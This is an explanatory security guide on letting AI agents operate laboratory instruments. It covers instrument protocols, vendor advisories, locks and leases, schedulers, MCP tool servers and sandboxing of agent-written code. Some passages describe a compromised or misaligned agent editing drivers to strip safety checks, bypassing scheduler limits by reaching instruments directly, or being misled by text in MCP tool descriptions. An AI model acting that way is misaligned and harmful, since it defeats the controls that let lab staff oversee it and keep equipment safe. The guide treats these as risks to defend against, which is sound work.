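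Having many types of instrument can both help and harm a laboratory's security. The Polish attackers could disable equipment at more than 30 sites partly because such sites have similar devices. A laboratory with 16 types of instrument, like the A-Lab in Berkeley, is harder to disable with one technique, but it also has 16 sets of manuals and weaknesses, and usually no security engineer of its own. Common drivers are convenient because they let every instrument accept the same few basic commands, but an intruder or a confused agent then needs to understand only one interface to affect them all. This is a reason to give the agent access only to the instruments that its current experiment needs.

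The lesson of the blast furnace applies to only some machines. Cutting the power safely stops a plate reader and probably most liquid handlers, but it may be the wrong way to stop a reaction that needs constant cooling, or an arm that drops what it is holding when it loses power. A single stop button for the whole room could therefore make one of the machines more dangerous, so the harm list should record the safe state for each machine, and someone should check it with the manufacturer before an emergency.

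Both the Polish heating plant and the American water utilities also had people on site who knew how to run the equipment without the compromised systems. An automated laboratory may have no such people, since it may run overnight with nobody there, on procedures that an agent wrote and no technician has carried out by hand. Before handing over control, the laboratory can disconnect the agent one evening in the middle of a harmless run and see whether the person on call can get into the building and finish the run.

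## Check the instruments and the protocols they use

An assessor tracing the robot arm's commands back from the motor first reaches the arm's controller and its protocol, the agreed format in which machines exchange messages. Some laboratory protocols date from when commands could come only from a computer at the other end of a short cable. Their designers had little reason to make instruments check who sent a command, and many instruments still don't.

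For each instrument, the assessor should find out whether it can verify who sent a command and whether it encrypts its traffic, so that others on the network cannot read or alter it. The protocol may also provide a way to specify operating limits, such as the ranges of temperature, speed or dose that commands must stay within. A program may be able to reserve the instrument for a whole run. Reservation helps prevent mistakes as well as attacks, since two harmless programs can ruin a run by alternately controlling the same heater.

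### Serial cables and SCPI

Many instruments take commands over a serial cable, often using the RS-232 standard. The connection doesn't verify the sender or encrypt commands, so any device plugged into the other end can control the instrument. The protection is physical, because an intruder needs to reach the cable or the computer attached to it.

That protection ends when somebody connects the instrument to a network. *Control of parallelized bioreactors I* describes a block of 48 small stirred bioreactors with a serial connection. The researchers wrote a server that makes the block's commands available on the local network, and their scheduler uses it to start and stop the stirring and change its speed. The bioreactors still cannot identify who sent a command, so the server has to check. In such cases, the assessor should examine the server as closely as the instrument.

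SCPI is a standard set of text commands for test equipment such as power supplies and oscilloscopes. Zhu and colleagues note that it doesn't cover analytical chemistry or life-science instruments, so it matters more in a physics or electronics laboratory. SCPI has no security of its own and relies on the connection that carries it for protection. *IVI Updates for Secure Network Connections* (Mueller, 2022) describes a 2020 revision that added encryption to one such connection, a network protocol from 2010 called HiSLIP. Under the revision, the instrument presents a certificate, a digital proof of identity like the one a website presents to a browser.

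The revision lets a program confirm that it has reached the right instrument, but the instrument's owner can configure it to accept anonymous connections instead of requiring a password or certificate from the program. A program can also turn encryption off to make a transfer faster. The instrument maker Zahner warns in *Secure Communication (TLS)* that encryption does not prove which device is answering unless the program also checks the device's certificate. A program that skips this check can connect to an impostor even with encryption on.

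Many SCPI instruments can report the highest and lowest values that a setting accepts. For a power supply, that range is what the supply can deliver, which may be far more than the sample can withstand. HiSLIP lets a program lock an instrument, but the program has to request the lock. Keysight's *Using Locks*, the documentation for an instrument-control library, warns that opening a connection does not give a program exclusive use of the instrument.

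### Modbus and EPICS

Modbus, a protocol from 1979, is common in pumps, heaters and industrial controllers. The A-Lab in Berkeley uses it for some devices, according to Zhu and colleagues. A typical command writes a number into a numbered memory location. Ordinary Modbus messages are not encrypted, and they include neither proof of who sent them nor the number's unit. A program also cannot reserve a device for its own use. The messages contain no limit on the number, so any limit has to be in the device itself.

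A later security specification, *MODBUS MB-TCP Specification* (2018), adds TLS, the encryption that secure websites use. TLS helps only if the device and the driver both support it. Unless the manual mentions TLS support, an assessor should assume that a Modbus device will accept commands from anyone who can connect to it.

EPICS, the control system at the Advanced Photon Source and many accelerators, gives each reading or setting a name and lets programs read or change it over the network. A facility can restrict who may change a setting. However, *AuthN & AuthZ*, in the Secure PVAccess documentation, explains that on older connections a program states its identity without proof or gives none. Restrictions based on unproven identities can stop an agent that uses its assigned identity from changing the wrong setting by mistake, but they cannot stop an intruder who uses someone else's.

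The Secure PVAccess extension adds encryption and certificates to EPICS. In April 2025, its developers were testing it at four laboratories (SLAC, Fermilab and Oak Ridge in the United States, and ISIS in Britain), according to *EPICS Cybersecurity Update* (EPICS Collaboration Meeting, 2025). By September, McIntyre was presenting it as "production-grade" in *Cyber Secure Experimental Physics and Industrial Control System* (2025). According to the Secure PVAccess documentation, one release depended on changes that the main EPICS code did not yet include. Facilities can upgrade gradually because the extension also works with older equipment. An assessor should therefore check whether an upgraded instrument still accepts the old unverified connections.

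EPICS can store upper and lower limits with a setting, but Modbus cannot. The assessor should find out who can change those limits, since an agent with that permission could widen them. EPICS has no general way to reserve a device for one program, so the scheduler has to keep other programs from using it.

### OPC UA and its laboratory extension

OPC UA is an industrial protocol with much stronger security features. *Security Analysis of Vendor Implementations of the OPC UA Protocol* (2021) lists three modes: machines can exchange messages with no protection, sign them so that the receiver can detect tampering, or sign and encrypt them. Users can connect anonymously, with a password or with a certificate. Owners do not have to choose any of the secure options.

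*Easing the Conscience with OPC UA* (2020), an internet-wide study of insecure installations, describes OPC UA as secure by design but reports that poor configuration can make an installation insecure. The study recommends forbidding anonymous users. It also explains that an OPC UA server can apply different access rules to individual items. An agent could therefore be allowed to read every temperature in an incubator but change only one setting.

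The OPC Foundation's *FAQ on Industrial Ethernet Security Concepts* (2022) reports that Germany's cybersecurity office, the BSI, has examined the OPC UA specification for systematic errors. Such a review is useful when choosing a protocol, but it doesn't show whether the protocol's security features are switched on in a particular incubator.

LADS, the Laboratory and Analytical Device Standard, extends OPC UA with descriptions of laboratory equipment. In an example from the OPC Foundation, the non-profit organisation behind both standards, LADS can present a bioreactor with two vessels as two "functional units", each with its own sensor, motor and program. Each unit typically has only one user at a time. LADS also reports each unit's state and can include alarms about the device's health. An agent that reads the state has a better chance of noticing that a run has stopped than one that receives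 only a "done" message.

OPC UA can attach a unit and a normal range to a number, but the instrument's maker decides whether the instrument rejects a value outside that range, accepts it, or replaces it with the nearest permitted one. The assessor should ask the maker, or try a harmless setting just outside the range.

OPC UA has a lock that lets one program reserve an instrument. Under the OPC Foundation's *InitLock Method*, the instrument "should" reject changes from other programs while the lock is held, though they can usually still read from it. In a technical standard, "should" normally marks a recommendation, so the assessor needs to test whether the instrument rejects these changes and whether the lock also blocks a stop command from a second program. If it does block the command, the person on call needs another way to halt the run.

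The lock expires after a period of inactivity. This frees the instrument if the program holding the lock crashes, but the next program may then take control of a vessel that is still hot. After a lock expires, a scheduler should check the instrument's physical state before starting another program.

### SiLA 2 and its critics

SiLA 2 is an open standard for laboratory instruments. Each instrument runs a server that other programs can find automatically on the network. The server offers "features", which are groups of related commands and readings. Zhu and colleagues call SiLA 2 the most mature open standard for connecting instruments, but argue that it has no way to express physical safety limits, no way to reserve an instrument for exclusive use, and no provisions for AI.

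The paper makes this argument in support of LAP, the protocol it proposes, which would sit above SiLA 2 and add reservation, limits and human approval of hazardous actions. LAP was an untested design when the paper was published in June 2026, and the paper's case for it depends on the gaps it describes in existing standards.

SiLA's code contradicts the claim about reservation. Five years before LAP, *LockController Implementation* (Armin, 2021) contributed code for a locking feature that SiLA classes as a core feature. The claim about limits is partly right. UniteLabs, which makes SiLA 2 software, shows in *data types* that a command's parameters can have a minimum, a maximum and a unit. A maker could therefore cap a heater at 80 degrees. But the cap is part of a fixed description of the command, so it would be the same whether the vessel held water or a flammable solvent.

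SiLA 2 also has features for checking a user's identity and permissions. Mertsch (2023) proposed a small correction to the description of one of them in *Resolve "AuthorizationService*. A feature protects an instrument only if the maker included it, so the assessor should list the features each instrument offers and confirm that they include locking and sign-in.

Encryption varies between products too. CETONI's *SiLA 2 Add-on*, the manual for a laboratory control program, explains that connections are normally encrypted, but a user can accept a certificate from an unknown issuer or connect without encryption. CETONI intends unencrypted connections only for testing. In *How to secure your connectors* (2024), UniteLabs tells developers that they must supply a certificate to switch encryption on. An early version of the *Python implementation of the SiLA 2 standard for lab automation* had no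 encryption, although the specification called for it. Drivers built on that version may still be running.

The SiLA consortium says it treats security as part of the standard's core and has working groups on cybersecurity and AI. In *Secure Software Development Life-Cycle for Lab Automation*, Marc Porr, a SiLA director who heads the cybersecurity group, proposes building security into every stage of developing laboratory software. This work may improve future products, but it doesn't change the settings on instruments that laboratories already own.

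The table shows what each protocol can provide. Wherever an entry depends on an option, the assessor has to look at the actual instrument.

| Protocol | Identifies the sender | Encrypts traffic | States operating limits | Reserves the device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCPI over a serial cable | No | No | Many instruments report a setting's range | No |
| SCPI over HiSLIP, 2020 revision | Optional | Yes, but a program can turn it off | Many instruments report a setting's range | Yes, if the program requests a lock |
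| Modbus | Only in the secure version | Only in the secure version | No | No |
| EPICS | Reliably only with Secure PVAccess | Only with Secure PVAccess | Yes, stored with the setting | No general mechanism |
| OPC UA with LADS | Optional | Optional | Yes, but enforcement depends on the maker | Yes, if the maker supports locks |
| SiLA 2 | Optional feature | Normally, but some products allow exceptions | Yes, for a command's parameters | Optional feature |

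### Three security advisories

A secure protocol protects only the connection that uses it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has described serious flaws in three laboratory products, and all the flaws were in other software on the instrument or its computer.

CISA's *Illumina Universal Copy Service* describes two flaws in a program on many of Illumina's DNA sequencers. The program could accept connections from any network the instrument was on, a flaw that CISA gave the maximum severity score of 10.0. It also ran with more privileges than it needed. An intruder could have run software on the instrument without logging in, and changed its settings or data.

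FDA's *Illumina Cybersecurity Vulnerability Affecting the Universal Copy Service Software* (2023) warns that the flaws could cause patients' results to be missing, incorrect or altered, and could lead to a data breach. Illumina itself had reported the flaws to CISA, and neither agency knew of any exploitation. A software patch fixes them. Illumina notified its customers on 5 April 2023, and the FDA later classified this action as a recall. The FDA asked owners who thought they should have received a notice but hadn't to contact Illumina. Laboratories that bought their sequencers second-hand could easily have missed the notice.

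CISA's *Oxford Nanopore Technologies MinKNOW* (2025) describes three flaws in the software that runs the company's sequencers. Versions before 24.06 had remote access switched on by default and did not properly check who was connecting, so someone on the same network could have watched a run, stopped it or redirected its data. Stored login credentials were also poorly protected, which could have given an intruder lasting access. The third flaw could have let another user of the same computer block all commands to the sequencer.

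Sara Rampazzi, Christina Boucher, Carson Stillman and Jonathan Bravo of the University of Florida reported the MinKNOW flaws to the manufacturer. CISA knew of no exploitation and relayed the company's advice to update the software and keep remote access off unless strictly necessary. The advisory's list of affected versions excludes 24.11, but its descriptions of two flaws include it, so the safer course is to install a later version, as the advisory recommends.

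The third product is Eppendorf's BioFlo 320, a bioreactor for growing cells or microbes under controlled conditions. It had a remote-screen feature, known as VNC, that let a person use the control panel from another computer. The feature relied on a hard-coded password, one the manufacturer had built into the product. According to CISA's *Eppendorf BioFlo 320* (2026), an outsider who knew the password and the unit's network address could have used every function on the panel. The feature also didn't encrypt its traffic.

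CISA scored the BioFlo flaw at 9.8. BIO-ISAC, which shares information about threats to the biological industries, reported the flaw. CISA again knew of no exploitation. Eppendorf shipped every unit with the feature off, and only someone standing at the machine could switch it on. Version 5.0 of the software removes the feature.

### What the flaws have in common

Each flaw let someone use the instrument or its computer without properly proving who they were. *Securing the Internet of Medical Things (IoMT)* (2025) lists a similar weakness in an older type of product, a factory account with a hard-coded password on Siemens blood gas analysers. It also had no known exploitation. An owner could have configured OPC UA or SiLA 2 perfectly on such an instrument and still left another way in. An assessor therefore has to find every route to the controls, including those the agent will never use.

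The BioFlo was exposed only if someone had switched on remote access. NIST's *CVE-2026-7251 Detail* (2026), the official US record of the flaw, also states this condition. It is reassuring for a laboratory whose staff operate the vessel by hand, but less so for an automated one, because an agent needs some form of remote access to do anything. The agent could use a different connection, but a remote screen is tempting when an instrument, like the plate reader at Carnegie Mellon, has no convenient programming interface. Neither CISA nor NIST says how many BioFlo units have the feature switched on.

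Flaws that require access to the instrument's computer usually get lower severity scores. But some laboratories install the agent on that computer, so a compromised or misaligned agent would already have that access. These laboratories should treat local flaws as urgently as remote ones and run the agent under its own restricted account.

"No known exploitation" is mildly reassuring. Criminals may have had little interest in sequencers, or may not have known about the flaws before the patches came out. But a laboratory that keeps no record of who connected to an instrument could have been attacked without having anything to report.

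None of the three advisories reports an injury, a broken machine or a spoiled experiment. For the two sequencers, the plausible harm is mostly a lost run, stolen data or a wrong result that affects a patient's treatment. The BioFlo bioreactor comes closer to physical danger, because whoever controls the panel controls the conditions in the vessel. The 9.8 score is good evidence that a stranger could have operated it, and they could very likely have ruined a culture. The score doesn't measure whether they could have made the vessel burst. Whether they could have hurt anyone depends on the vessel's contents, the settings the controller blocks, and protections such as a relief valve, none of which CISA's advisory covers.

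Three advisories also can't show how common such flaws are. They concern products that somebody examined, from manufacturers that responded with fixes.

### Checks before an agent gets control

The inventory should list everything that can pass a command to an instrument, including the workstation beside it, any adapter that connects a serial cable to the network, and any mobile connection for the manufacturer. For each item, the assessor records which protocols and remote services are switched on. SiLA 2's automatic discovery can help find instruments but will miss those that use only a serial cable. Network scans can freeze old controllers, so the laboratory should get the manufacturer's advice and run the scans between experiments.

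The assessor should take software versions from the instruments themselves, because purchase records go out of date. The assessor compares the versions of the firmware, control software and workstation operating system with notices from CISA and the manufacturer. One named person should receive new notices. CISA advises organisations to analyse the impact of a defensive measure before they introduce it. An update might change how an instrument responds to its driver, so a technician should run a known sample after each update and confirm that the limits still work.

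Someone then has to go to each instrument and check its remote access settings. The current manual may not cover them all. Eppendorf, for example, has removed the VNC instructions from its BioFlo manuals, so a technician with a new manual and an old unit might not know the feature exists. Eppendorf also recommends allowing only administrators and supervisors to change the VNC setting. The check is worth repeating after every service visit, in case an engineer switched on a remote access feature and forgot about it.

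The agent, each technician and each manufacturer should have separate accounts, so that the laboratory can remove one account without locking out the other users and can tell from the log who sent a command. If an instrument allows only one account, as many do, the laboratory can require individual logins on the computer that runs the driver and block every other route to the instrument. The laboratory should treat an instrument with a hard-coded password as if it had no password.

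Network separation limits the damage from undiscovered flaws. In all three advisories, CISA recommends keeping equipment off the internet, behind a firewall and apart from the office network. It adds that a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection for remote users, is only as secure as the devices connected to it. An intruder can use a researcher's infected laptop to get through a VPN that has no flaws of its own.

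A laboratory can put its instruments on their own network and have them accept connections only from the computer that runs their drivers. The agent's computer should be able to reach the scheduler or the MCP server but not the instruments directly, because the agent could then bypass any limits that the scheduler or server enforces. The network should also block connections between instruments that don't need to communicate, so that an intruder who has compromised the plate reader cannot reach the robot arm from it.

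*Implementing a digital infrastructure for the lab using a central laboratory server* (Porr, Lange and colleagues, 2020) describes a laboratory in which all devices communicate through a central server. The server also records measurements and tasks, and older devices connect to it through a hardware gateway. This lets the laboratory check commands and keep records in one place, but it also makes the server an especially valuable target for attackers, and a server failure could halt every experiment at once.

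The firewall also has to control outgoing connections. SiLA 2 version 1.1 lets an instrument's server start the connection itself, which SiLA promotes as a way to reach instruments on isolated networks from outside. A firewall that blocks only incoming traffic would allow this. The laboratory should allow outgoing connections only to a short list of destinations. The instrument still needs operating limits, because even good network separation cannot stop a harmful command that arrives by a permitted route.

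Some instruments will never receive a patch, perhaps because the manufacturer has closed or the software works only on an obsolete operating system. The laboratory can switch off the vulnerable service, if the experiment doesn't need it, and put the instrument behind a dedicated computer that passes on only the commands the experiment uses. An ordinary firewall gives less protection, because it typically controls which computers may connect but not which commands they may send. If neither measure is possible, a technician can operate the instrument by hand and give the agent only the results.

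The harm list helps the assessor decide how much protection each instrument needs. An unpatched plate reader behind a dedicated computer is probably acceptable. If a heated vessel's only temperature limit is in the flawed software, the agent should have no control over the vessel until the laboratory replaces it or fits an independent cut-out. The assessor should record who accepted each exception and set a date to review it, because a later network change could reconnect the instrument without anyone noticing.

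## Check the schedulers, drivers and agent connections

Once the instruments accept commands only from the computer that runs their drivers, that computer and the scheduler above it can operate every instrument in the room. An intruder who takes over the scheduler, rather than a single instrument, controls the plate reader, the liquid handler and the robot arm. The intruder often gets the passwords for all three as well, because the scheduler logs in to each instrument for whoever submitted the experiment.

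Recent designs concentrate this power further, since wide access makes an agent more useful. *From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026) describes an agent connection to the Experiment Orchestration System (EOS), a scheduler built at the University of North Carolina. Its MCP server offers more than 40 tools that cover nearly everything EOS can do, including operating devices and administering the system. EOS's own agent uses the server, and outside agents can connect to it. Du and colleagues describe BAIT MCP, a single tool server that can work with any of the dozens of Advanced Photon Source stations that share a standard software set-up. Staff at each station don't have to write their own server, but a flaw in BAIT MCP would affect every station that runs it.

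For each program in this layer, the assessor should write down which instruments it can command, which credentials it stores, and who can connect to it.

### One queue that owns the hardware

A technician could start the liquid handler from the manufacturer's software while an agent is halfway through a plate. Passwords and firewalls won't prevent this collision, because the technician and the agent both have permission to use the machine.

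The simplest remedy is to let one program own the hardware and perform one operation at a time. Bluesky Queue Server does this at the Advanced Photon Source, where it queues and runs measurement plans. Du and colleagues explain that when an agent asks for a motor's position through BAIT MCP, the Queue Server answers in the background, even during a scan. A request to move the motor needs the same slot that runs the plans, which holds only one operation, so the Queue Server refuses the move during a scan regardless of why the agent requested it.

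The Queue Server cannot stop a person from moving a motor by hand or a second program from connecting directly to EPICS. BAIT MCP is designed on the assumption that nothing else controls the instrument. An assessor can test that assumption by finding out which other computers the control system accepts changes from. Du and colleagues also deliberately left an approval step out of BAIT MCP because they want the harness to ask the operator, so a harness without that step will move hardware with no review.

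They recommend closing the side route with a dedicated EPICS gateway between the agent's computer and the control system. The gateway lets the agent read a named list of settings and change only those that its task requires. If the agent's computer can reach the control system only through the gateway, no script or change to the agent's code can lift the restriction. Staff who connect from other computers don't pass through the gateway, so they still need a rule about when to leave the equipment alone.

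*Bluesky Queue Server* (Gavrilov, 2024) explains that a separate web server handles sign-in and access control for the Queue Server, but that programs can also communicate with the core directly. An assessor who has examined only the web sign-in should also find out which computers can connect directly and whether the facility has turned on Bluesky's encryption for that connection. Bluesky also supports permissions for groups of users, and the agent should have its own group.

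The agent should also have its own API key (a password for programs) rather than share one, just as it has its own account on the instruments. Control System Studio's *Queue Server* describes two desktop applications that share one connection and sign in with an API key, which the user stores in a setting or a file. Anyone who can read the file can use the key.

According to Bluesky, closing the Queue Server's manager from the keyboard interrupts a running plan without asking for confirmation. Staff can remove this risk by running the manager as a background service.

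### Locks with an owner and an expiry time

Many laboratories have no single queue because each manufacturer supplies its own control program, so they need a shared lock. Du and colleagues recommend that every route that can change the instrument, including operators' screens and old scripts, should use the same lock. The lock should record who holds it and what it covers, expire if the holder crashes, and let an operator revoke it. A guard inside the agent's software prevents two simultaneous calls from one session but has no effect on a second program.

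The OPC UA lock has most of these features. Under the OPC Foundation's specification, it records the application and the user, shows the time remaining, and lets an administrator break it. The timer restarts with each request from the holder and keeps renewing while the holder subscribes to the instrument's readings. A stalled agent could therefore keep the lock for hours if its software still receives temperatures. The person on call at night needs the rights to break the lock, but should inspect the instrument first because, according to the specification, breaking a lock can leave the device in an inconsistent state.

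AliceO2Group documents a sensible precaution in the control software for ALICE, a particle detector at CERN. Only certain roles can release another user's lock by force, and the screen shows a confirmation prompt if the detector is active.

A lock is also only as trustworthy as the client identity attached to it. In selfpatch's *Locking API*, a design for robots, each client generates its own identifier. This distinguishes programs that each use their own identifier, but it doesn't prove who sent a command, so the laboratory also needs a way to authenticate clients. The driver has to support the lock too. SiLA's *LockController example* (2021) was written partly to test how well SiLA's Python tools could handle the necessary client data at the time.

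The Model Hardware Standard (MHS) lets agents operate several instruments in parallel, but Anthropic mentions no lock or reservation system in its announcement of the standard. Until the full text is public, a laboratory that uses MHS should plan to supply its own system.

### When the lock expires before the work is done

A program may not notice that a lock it holds has expired. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) explains that a program can freeze for minutes while its computer reclaims memory, and that a network can deliver messages late, as in a GitHub incident with delays of about 90 seconds. Checking the clock just before sending a command doesn't solve the problem, because the program can freeze between the two steps.

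LAP, the protocol that Zhu and colleagues propose, deals with this by numbering its reservations, which it calls leases. Each new lease on an instrument gets a token with a higher number than the last, and a command must carry the token of the lease it relies on. In the invented example below, two agents share a liquid handler.

| Time | What happens | Current lease |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | Agent A reserves the liquid handler until 14:10:00 | 7 |
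| 14:09:40 | A's software sees that 20 seconds remain, prepares a command to dispense into position 3, and freezes before sending it | 7 |
| 14:10:00 | The lease expires because A has not renewed it | None |
| 14:10:15 | Agent B reserves the liquid handler until 14:20:15 | 8 |
| 14:10:50 | The robot arm puts B's plate in position 3 | 8 |
| 14:11:30 | A's software recovers and sends its command under lease 7 | 8 |
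| 14:11:31 | The liquid handler's server compares 7 with 8 and rejects the command with the error "LeaseExpired" | 8 |

Without the numbers, the late command would look valid, because it comes from a known agent and asks for a permitted volume, and the liquid would go into B's plate. After the rejection, A should request a new lease and reread the instrument's state before planning anything, because the plate its command was meant for is gone.

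The comparison has to happen at the instrument's end, because A has no record of the change. A liquid handler's firmware doesn't support lease numbers, so in LAP a server that wraps the instrument compares them. That server must be the only route to the machine. It must also retain the latest number after a restart, or an old command could get through.

Numbered leases don't help with a command that has already started. If A's command had arrived at 14:09:50 and taken a minute, the pipettes would still have been moving when B took over. An older version of the OPC Foundation's OPC UA specification states that a lock's expiry does not cancel a write in progress. This is probably the right choice for a machine, since stopping a pipette or an arm halfway can be worse than letting it finish. Under the current specification, a program can't get a new lock while conflicting operations are active.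 An assessor can test this by letting the lock expire in the middle of a long, harmless run and checking whether a second program can get it.

LAP's leases were untested when the paper came out, but their numbering method is much older. Kleppmann describes the same method for protecting stored files, and notes that the database HBase once had the bug it prevents. He also distinguishes locks that prevent duplicated work from locks that prevent damage. An ordinary timed lock is good enough for two agents that might analyse the same spectrum, because a failure would only waste some computing time. A robot arm needs the numbering or a single queue, because a failure could cause damage.

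LAP has two kinds of lease. An exclusive lease allows changes, while a shared lease allows only reading. An agent cannot get an exclusive lease while anyone holds a shared one, so a program that only monitors the temperature could block everyone else from making changes, although the emergency stop works regardless of leases. A coordinator can take a lease away from its holder, which cancels the holder's running task. Before doing this on a heated vessel, the laboratory should know what state the cancellation will leave the vessel in.

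### Old information and unclear replies

A technician removes a plate to look for bubbles and puts it back in a different position. The scheduler's record still shows the old position, so the next command sends the arm to the wrong place, even though the command is valid according to that record.

Du and colleagues recommend keeping a single record of the instrument's state that both the operator's screen and the agent read and update. B-PILOT, an application under development for several X-ray stations, works this way, and its screen remains usable when the agent is unavailable. When several programs update a record, each update should include the version number it was based on, so the system can reject updates based on an outdated version. Every reading should also include its time and source. An agent should not treat a missing reading as a normal one, and an empty error log is little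 evidence that no errors occurred if the program that collects them has stopped.

None of this would reveal the moved plate unless someone records the move or a sensor detects it. A barcode or camera check before the arm moves is cheap compared with replacing a broken pipette head.

Lost replies cause a different error. Suppose an agent tells a pump to add 5 millilitres of acid and gets no reply. The pump may never have received the command, or it may have added the acid before the connection failed. If the agent resends the command, the vessel could receive a double dose. Web software routinely retries failed requests, and harnesses retry failed calls to the model for good reason, so an engineer could easily do the same with pump commands.

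Du and colleagues' remedy is to give every operation an identifier and keep its record outside the agent's conversation, so that the record survives a crash. Before repeating a request, the agent or scheduler looks up what happened to the first one. Cancelled operations need the same check, because a request to cancel doesn't show that the machine has stopped.

A driver can still crash after the pump has moved but before recording the movement. If this happens during a hazardous addition, the agent should stop until someone weighs the vessel or a level sensor confirms whether the liquid was added. Engineers can also design commands that are safe to repeat. Sending "set the heater to 37 degrees" twice has the same result as sending it once, whereas sending "add 5 millilitres" twice adds 10 millilitres.

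### Drivers that an agent can call but not rewrite

An agent that can edit a driver can remove whatever checks the driver contains. *PUDA* (Ren, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Singapore in which an engineer writes a small driver for each machine, with methods such as "move to a position" or "dispense a volume". During a run, the agent can look up and call these methods, but it cannot change their code. A coding agent may help improve a driver between experiments, but the new version becomes available only after somebody has reviewed and validated it and restarted the service that runs it.

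Before a command reaches a machine, PUDA checks that the command exists, has all its inputs, and uses values of the right type within the allowed range. Each machine receives commands on its own channel, which keeps an instruction for the pump from reaching the arm. A separate channel does not give one agent exclusive use of a machine, so a laboratory with several agents should find out what happens when two of them use the same channel.

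PUDA generates the agent's list of commands from the driver's public methods, the parts of the code that other programs may call. An engineer who marked an internal function as public by mistake would make it available to the agent. The reviewer should read the generated list as well as the code, and check whether the agent needs each command.

The messaging system can store commands and replay them later, which is useful after a failure. An assessor should confirm that replaying a record for an investigation cannot resend the old commands to the machines.

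PUDA stores each project's records on the laboratory's own computers and can calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The laboratory can use the hash to detect tampering only if it keeps a copy of the hash where an intruder can't replace it. Local storage doesn't keep results private if the agent sends them to an outside model.

Ren and colleagues report that several laboratories have used PUDA for sample handling, materials synthesis and device measurement. They don't report how often its checks stopped a bad command, and they acknowledge that PUDA cannot guarantee every command is safe. The argument for PUDA is based on its design, which still seems much better than letting an agent write control code during a run.

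### Code that nobody has reviewed

Checking an agent's plan doesn't necessarily check the code that comes with it. EOS's validator examines the structured text that defines an experiment, but not the Python code that an agent writes to choose the next experiment. Angelopoulos and colleagues asked an agent 35 times to create the same colour-mixing experiment in a simulated laboratory. It failed twice, through accidental errors that matter little in a colour-mixing simulation. Once it left a necessary line out of the Python code, and once it mixed the colours without first fetching a beaker.

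Third-party extensions deserve more suspicion. Du and colleagues discuss Pi, an open-source harness whose extensions run with all the permissions of the user who starts them. The laboratory should review each extension before connecting it to instruments, pin its version, and review it again before an update. The same applies to skills, the instruction files that teach an agent a procedure, because they can include scripts. These scripts should reach the hardware only through the controlled interface that the agent uses.

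Agent-written code should run under a separate account with few permissions. Du and colleagues suggest Bubblewrap, a Linux tool that limits which parts of the file system a program can access. The program can then read the experiment's inputs and write its results to one folder, but access no other files. Containers can isolate whole tool servers in a similar way. The laboratory also has to limit the program's memory and computing time and allow network connections only to services it needs. The isolation settings need a review too, because a mistake in them can remove these protections.

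Passwords and keys should stay inside the service that uses them. For example, the agent asks the tool server to read the incubator, and the tool server signs in to it. A compromised agent can still misuse the incubator through the tool server while connected, but it cannot take the password and use it elsewhere later.

Agents also need fewer tools than their developers tend to give them. APEXA, an X-ray analysis system at the Advanced Photon Source, has 60 tools but splits its agent into five specialists, each with only the tools for its job, so the one that moves motors cannot overwrite files. EOS takes the simpler precaution of giving its agent read-only access to the results database. Access is harder to divide at the Advanced Photon Source's particle accelerator, which has a few million control channels and no natural boundaries between instruments. Most of the agents' work there is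 read-only, and they can change only the channels on an approved list.

### Advisories from 2026

Most security notices relevant to this layer concern general industrial software. In July 2026, CERT@VDE (2026), a German service that collects industrial security notices, listed a flaw in Opcenter X, manufacturing software from Siemens. Versions before V2604 could let an attacker bypass the sign-in and gain full access to the application. Siemens recommends updating. Factory management software does a job similar to a laboratory scheduler's, so the flaw is a fair illustration of what a failed sign-in would mean for a scheduler, but it is not evidence about any laboratory product.

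Viakoo's *Daily OT Security News* (2026) summarises a September notice from CISA about a flaw in an installer for the OPC UA discovery server, which helps programs find instruments. Someone at the computer during installation could have gained high-level privileges. Version 1.04.420 fixes the flaw, but few laboratories need to install it urgently, because nobody could exploit the flaw remotely and CISA knew of no attacks. The notice is still a reason to include installers and helper programs in the inventory, since they rarely appear on a diagram.

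Vulners' *PT-2026-40841*, a database entry, groups four MCP flaws from 2026 that all arise from the free text in an MCP server's replies. This text, which includes tool descriptions, can mislead an agent. The entry points to the individual notices but does not replace them. A laboratory should list its MCP servers by name and version, as it does its instruments, and subscribe to notices for each. Many are small open-source projects whose developers may never issue a formal advisory, so someone also has to follow each project's own announcements.

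### Laboratories that customers use from outside

In a cloud laboratory, the customer's agent and the owner's equipment are on different networks and are controlled by different organisations. The customer cannot see the machine and the owner cannot see what the agent has read, so neither can assess the whole system alone.

At Emerald Cloud Lab, the commercial laboratory that Coscientist used, scientists submit experiments through a programming interface and the company's own systems carry them out. Outside agents cannot find and command the individual instruments. This is an advantage for security, because the company's software can check the whole experiment before anything moves, and a compromised customer cannot command a motor directly. Zhu and colleagues, however, regard the restriction as a drawback.

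LAP would allow that direct connection. The agent would use a shared registry to find laboratories with a suitable instrument, but the registry would never relay commands, so an intruder in it could not operate anything. The agent would then obtain a credential from the owner and communicate directly with the instrument's server. The credential would cover only certain functions and sample sizes for a short time, and the owner could cancel a longer-lasting one early. A lease could also include a spending limit, which would stop an agent that kept ordering experiments all weekend.

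The drawback of this arrangement is that the instrument's server has to be reachable from outside. A central hub avoids that, but everyone then has to trust the hub, and its failure cuts off every laboratory that depends on it. Most owners would probably do better with their own gateway at the edge of the network. The gateway accepts a proposed experiment, checks it, and passes it to the scheduler. Du and colleagues use a comparable arrangement for image analysis, in which a computer with internet access exchanges files with the X-ray station but does not control its hardware.

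LAP lets any customer with a valid lease or credential trigger an emergency stop, even if the credential doesn't list that function. The stop therefore has to put every machine a customer can reach into the safe state given in the harm list. Otherwise, a customer who stops a machine as a precaution could cause an accident.

The software that connects the two networks needs the same scrutiny as the instruments. CERT@VDE's *Bulletins* (2026) includes a September notice from CISA about IXON's VPN client. Versions before 1.4.7 could let an attacker run software with high privileges on the computer where the client is installed. That computer may belong to a customer or a service engineer, in which case the laboratory's owner cannot patch it. The laboratory's owner can still require a current version of the client for access and limit what a remote computer can reach once it connects.

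Samples need checking too. LAP can attach a warning to a sample, for instance that it reacts with air, and the next instrument's server must compare the warning with its own limits. But no protocol can confirm that a tube's contents match its label, so the owner should decide which materials to accept on the customer's word and which to test on arrival.

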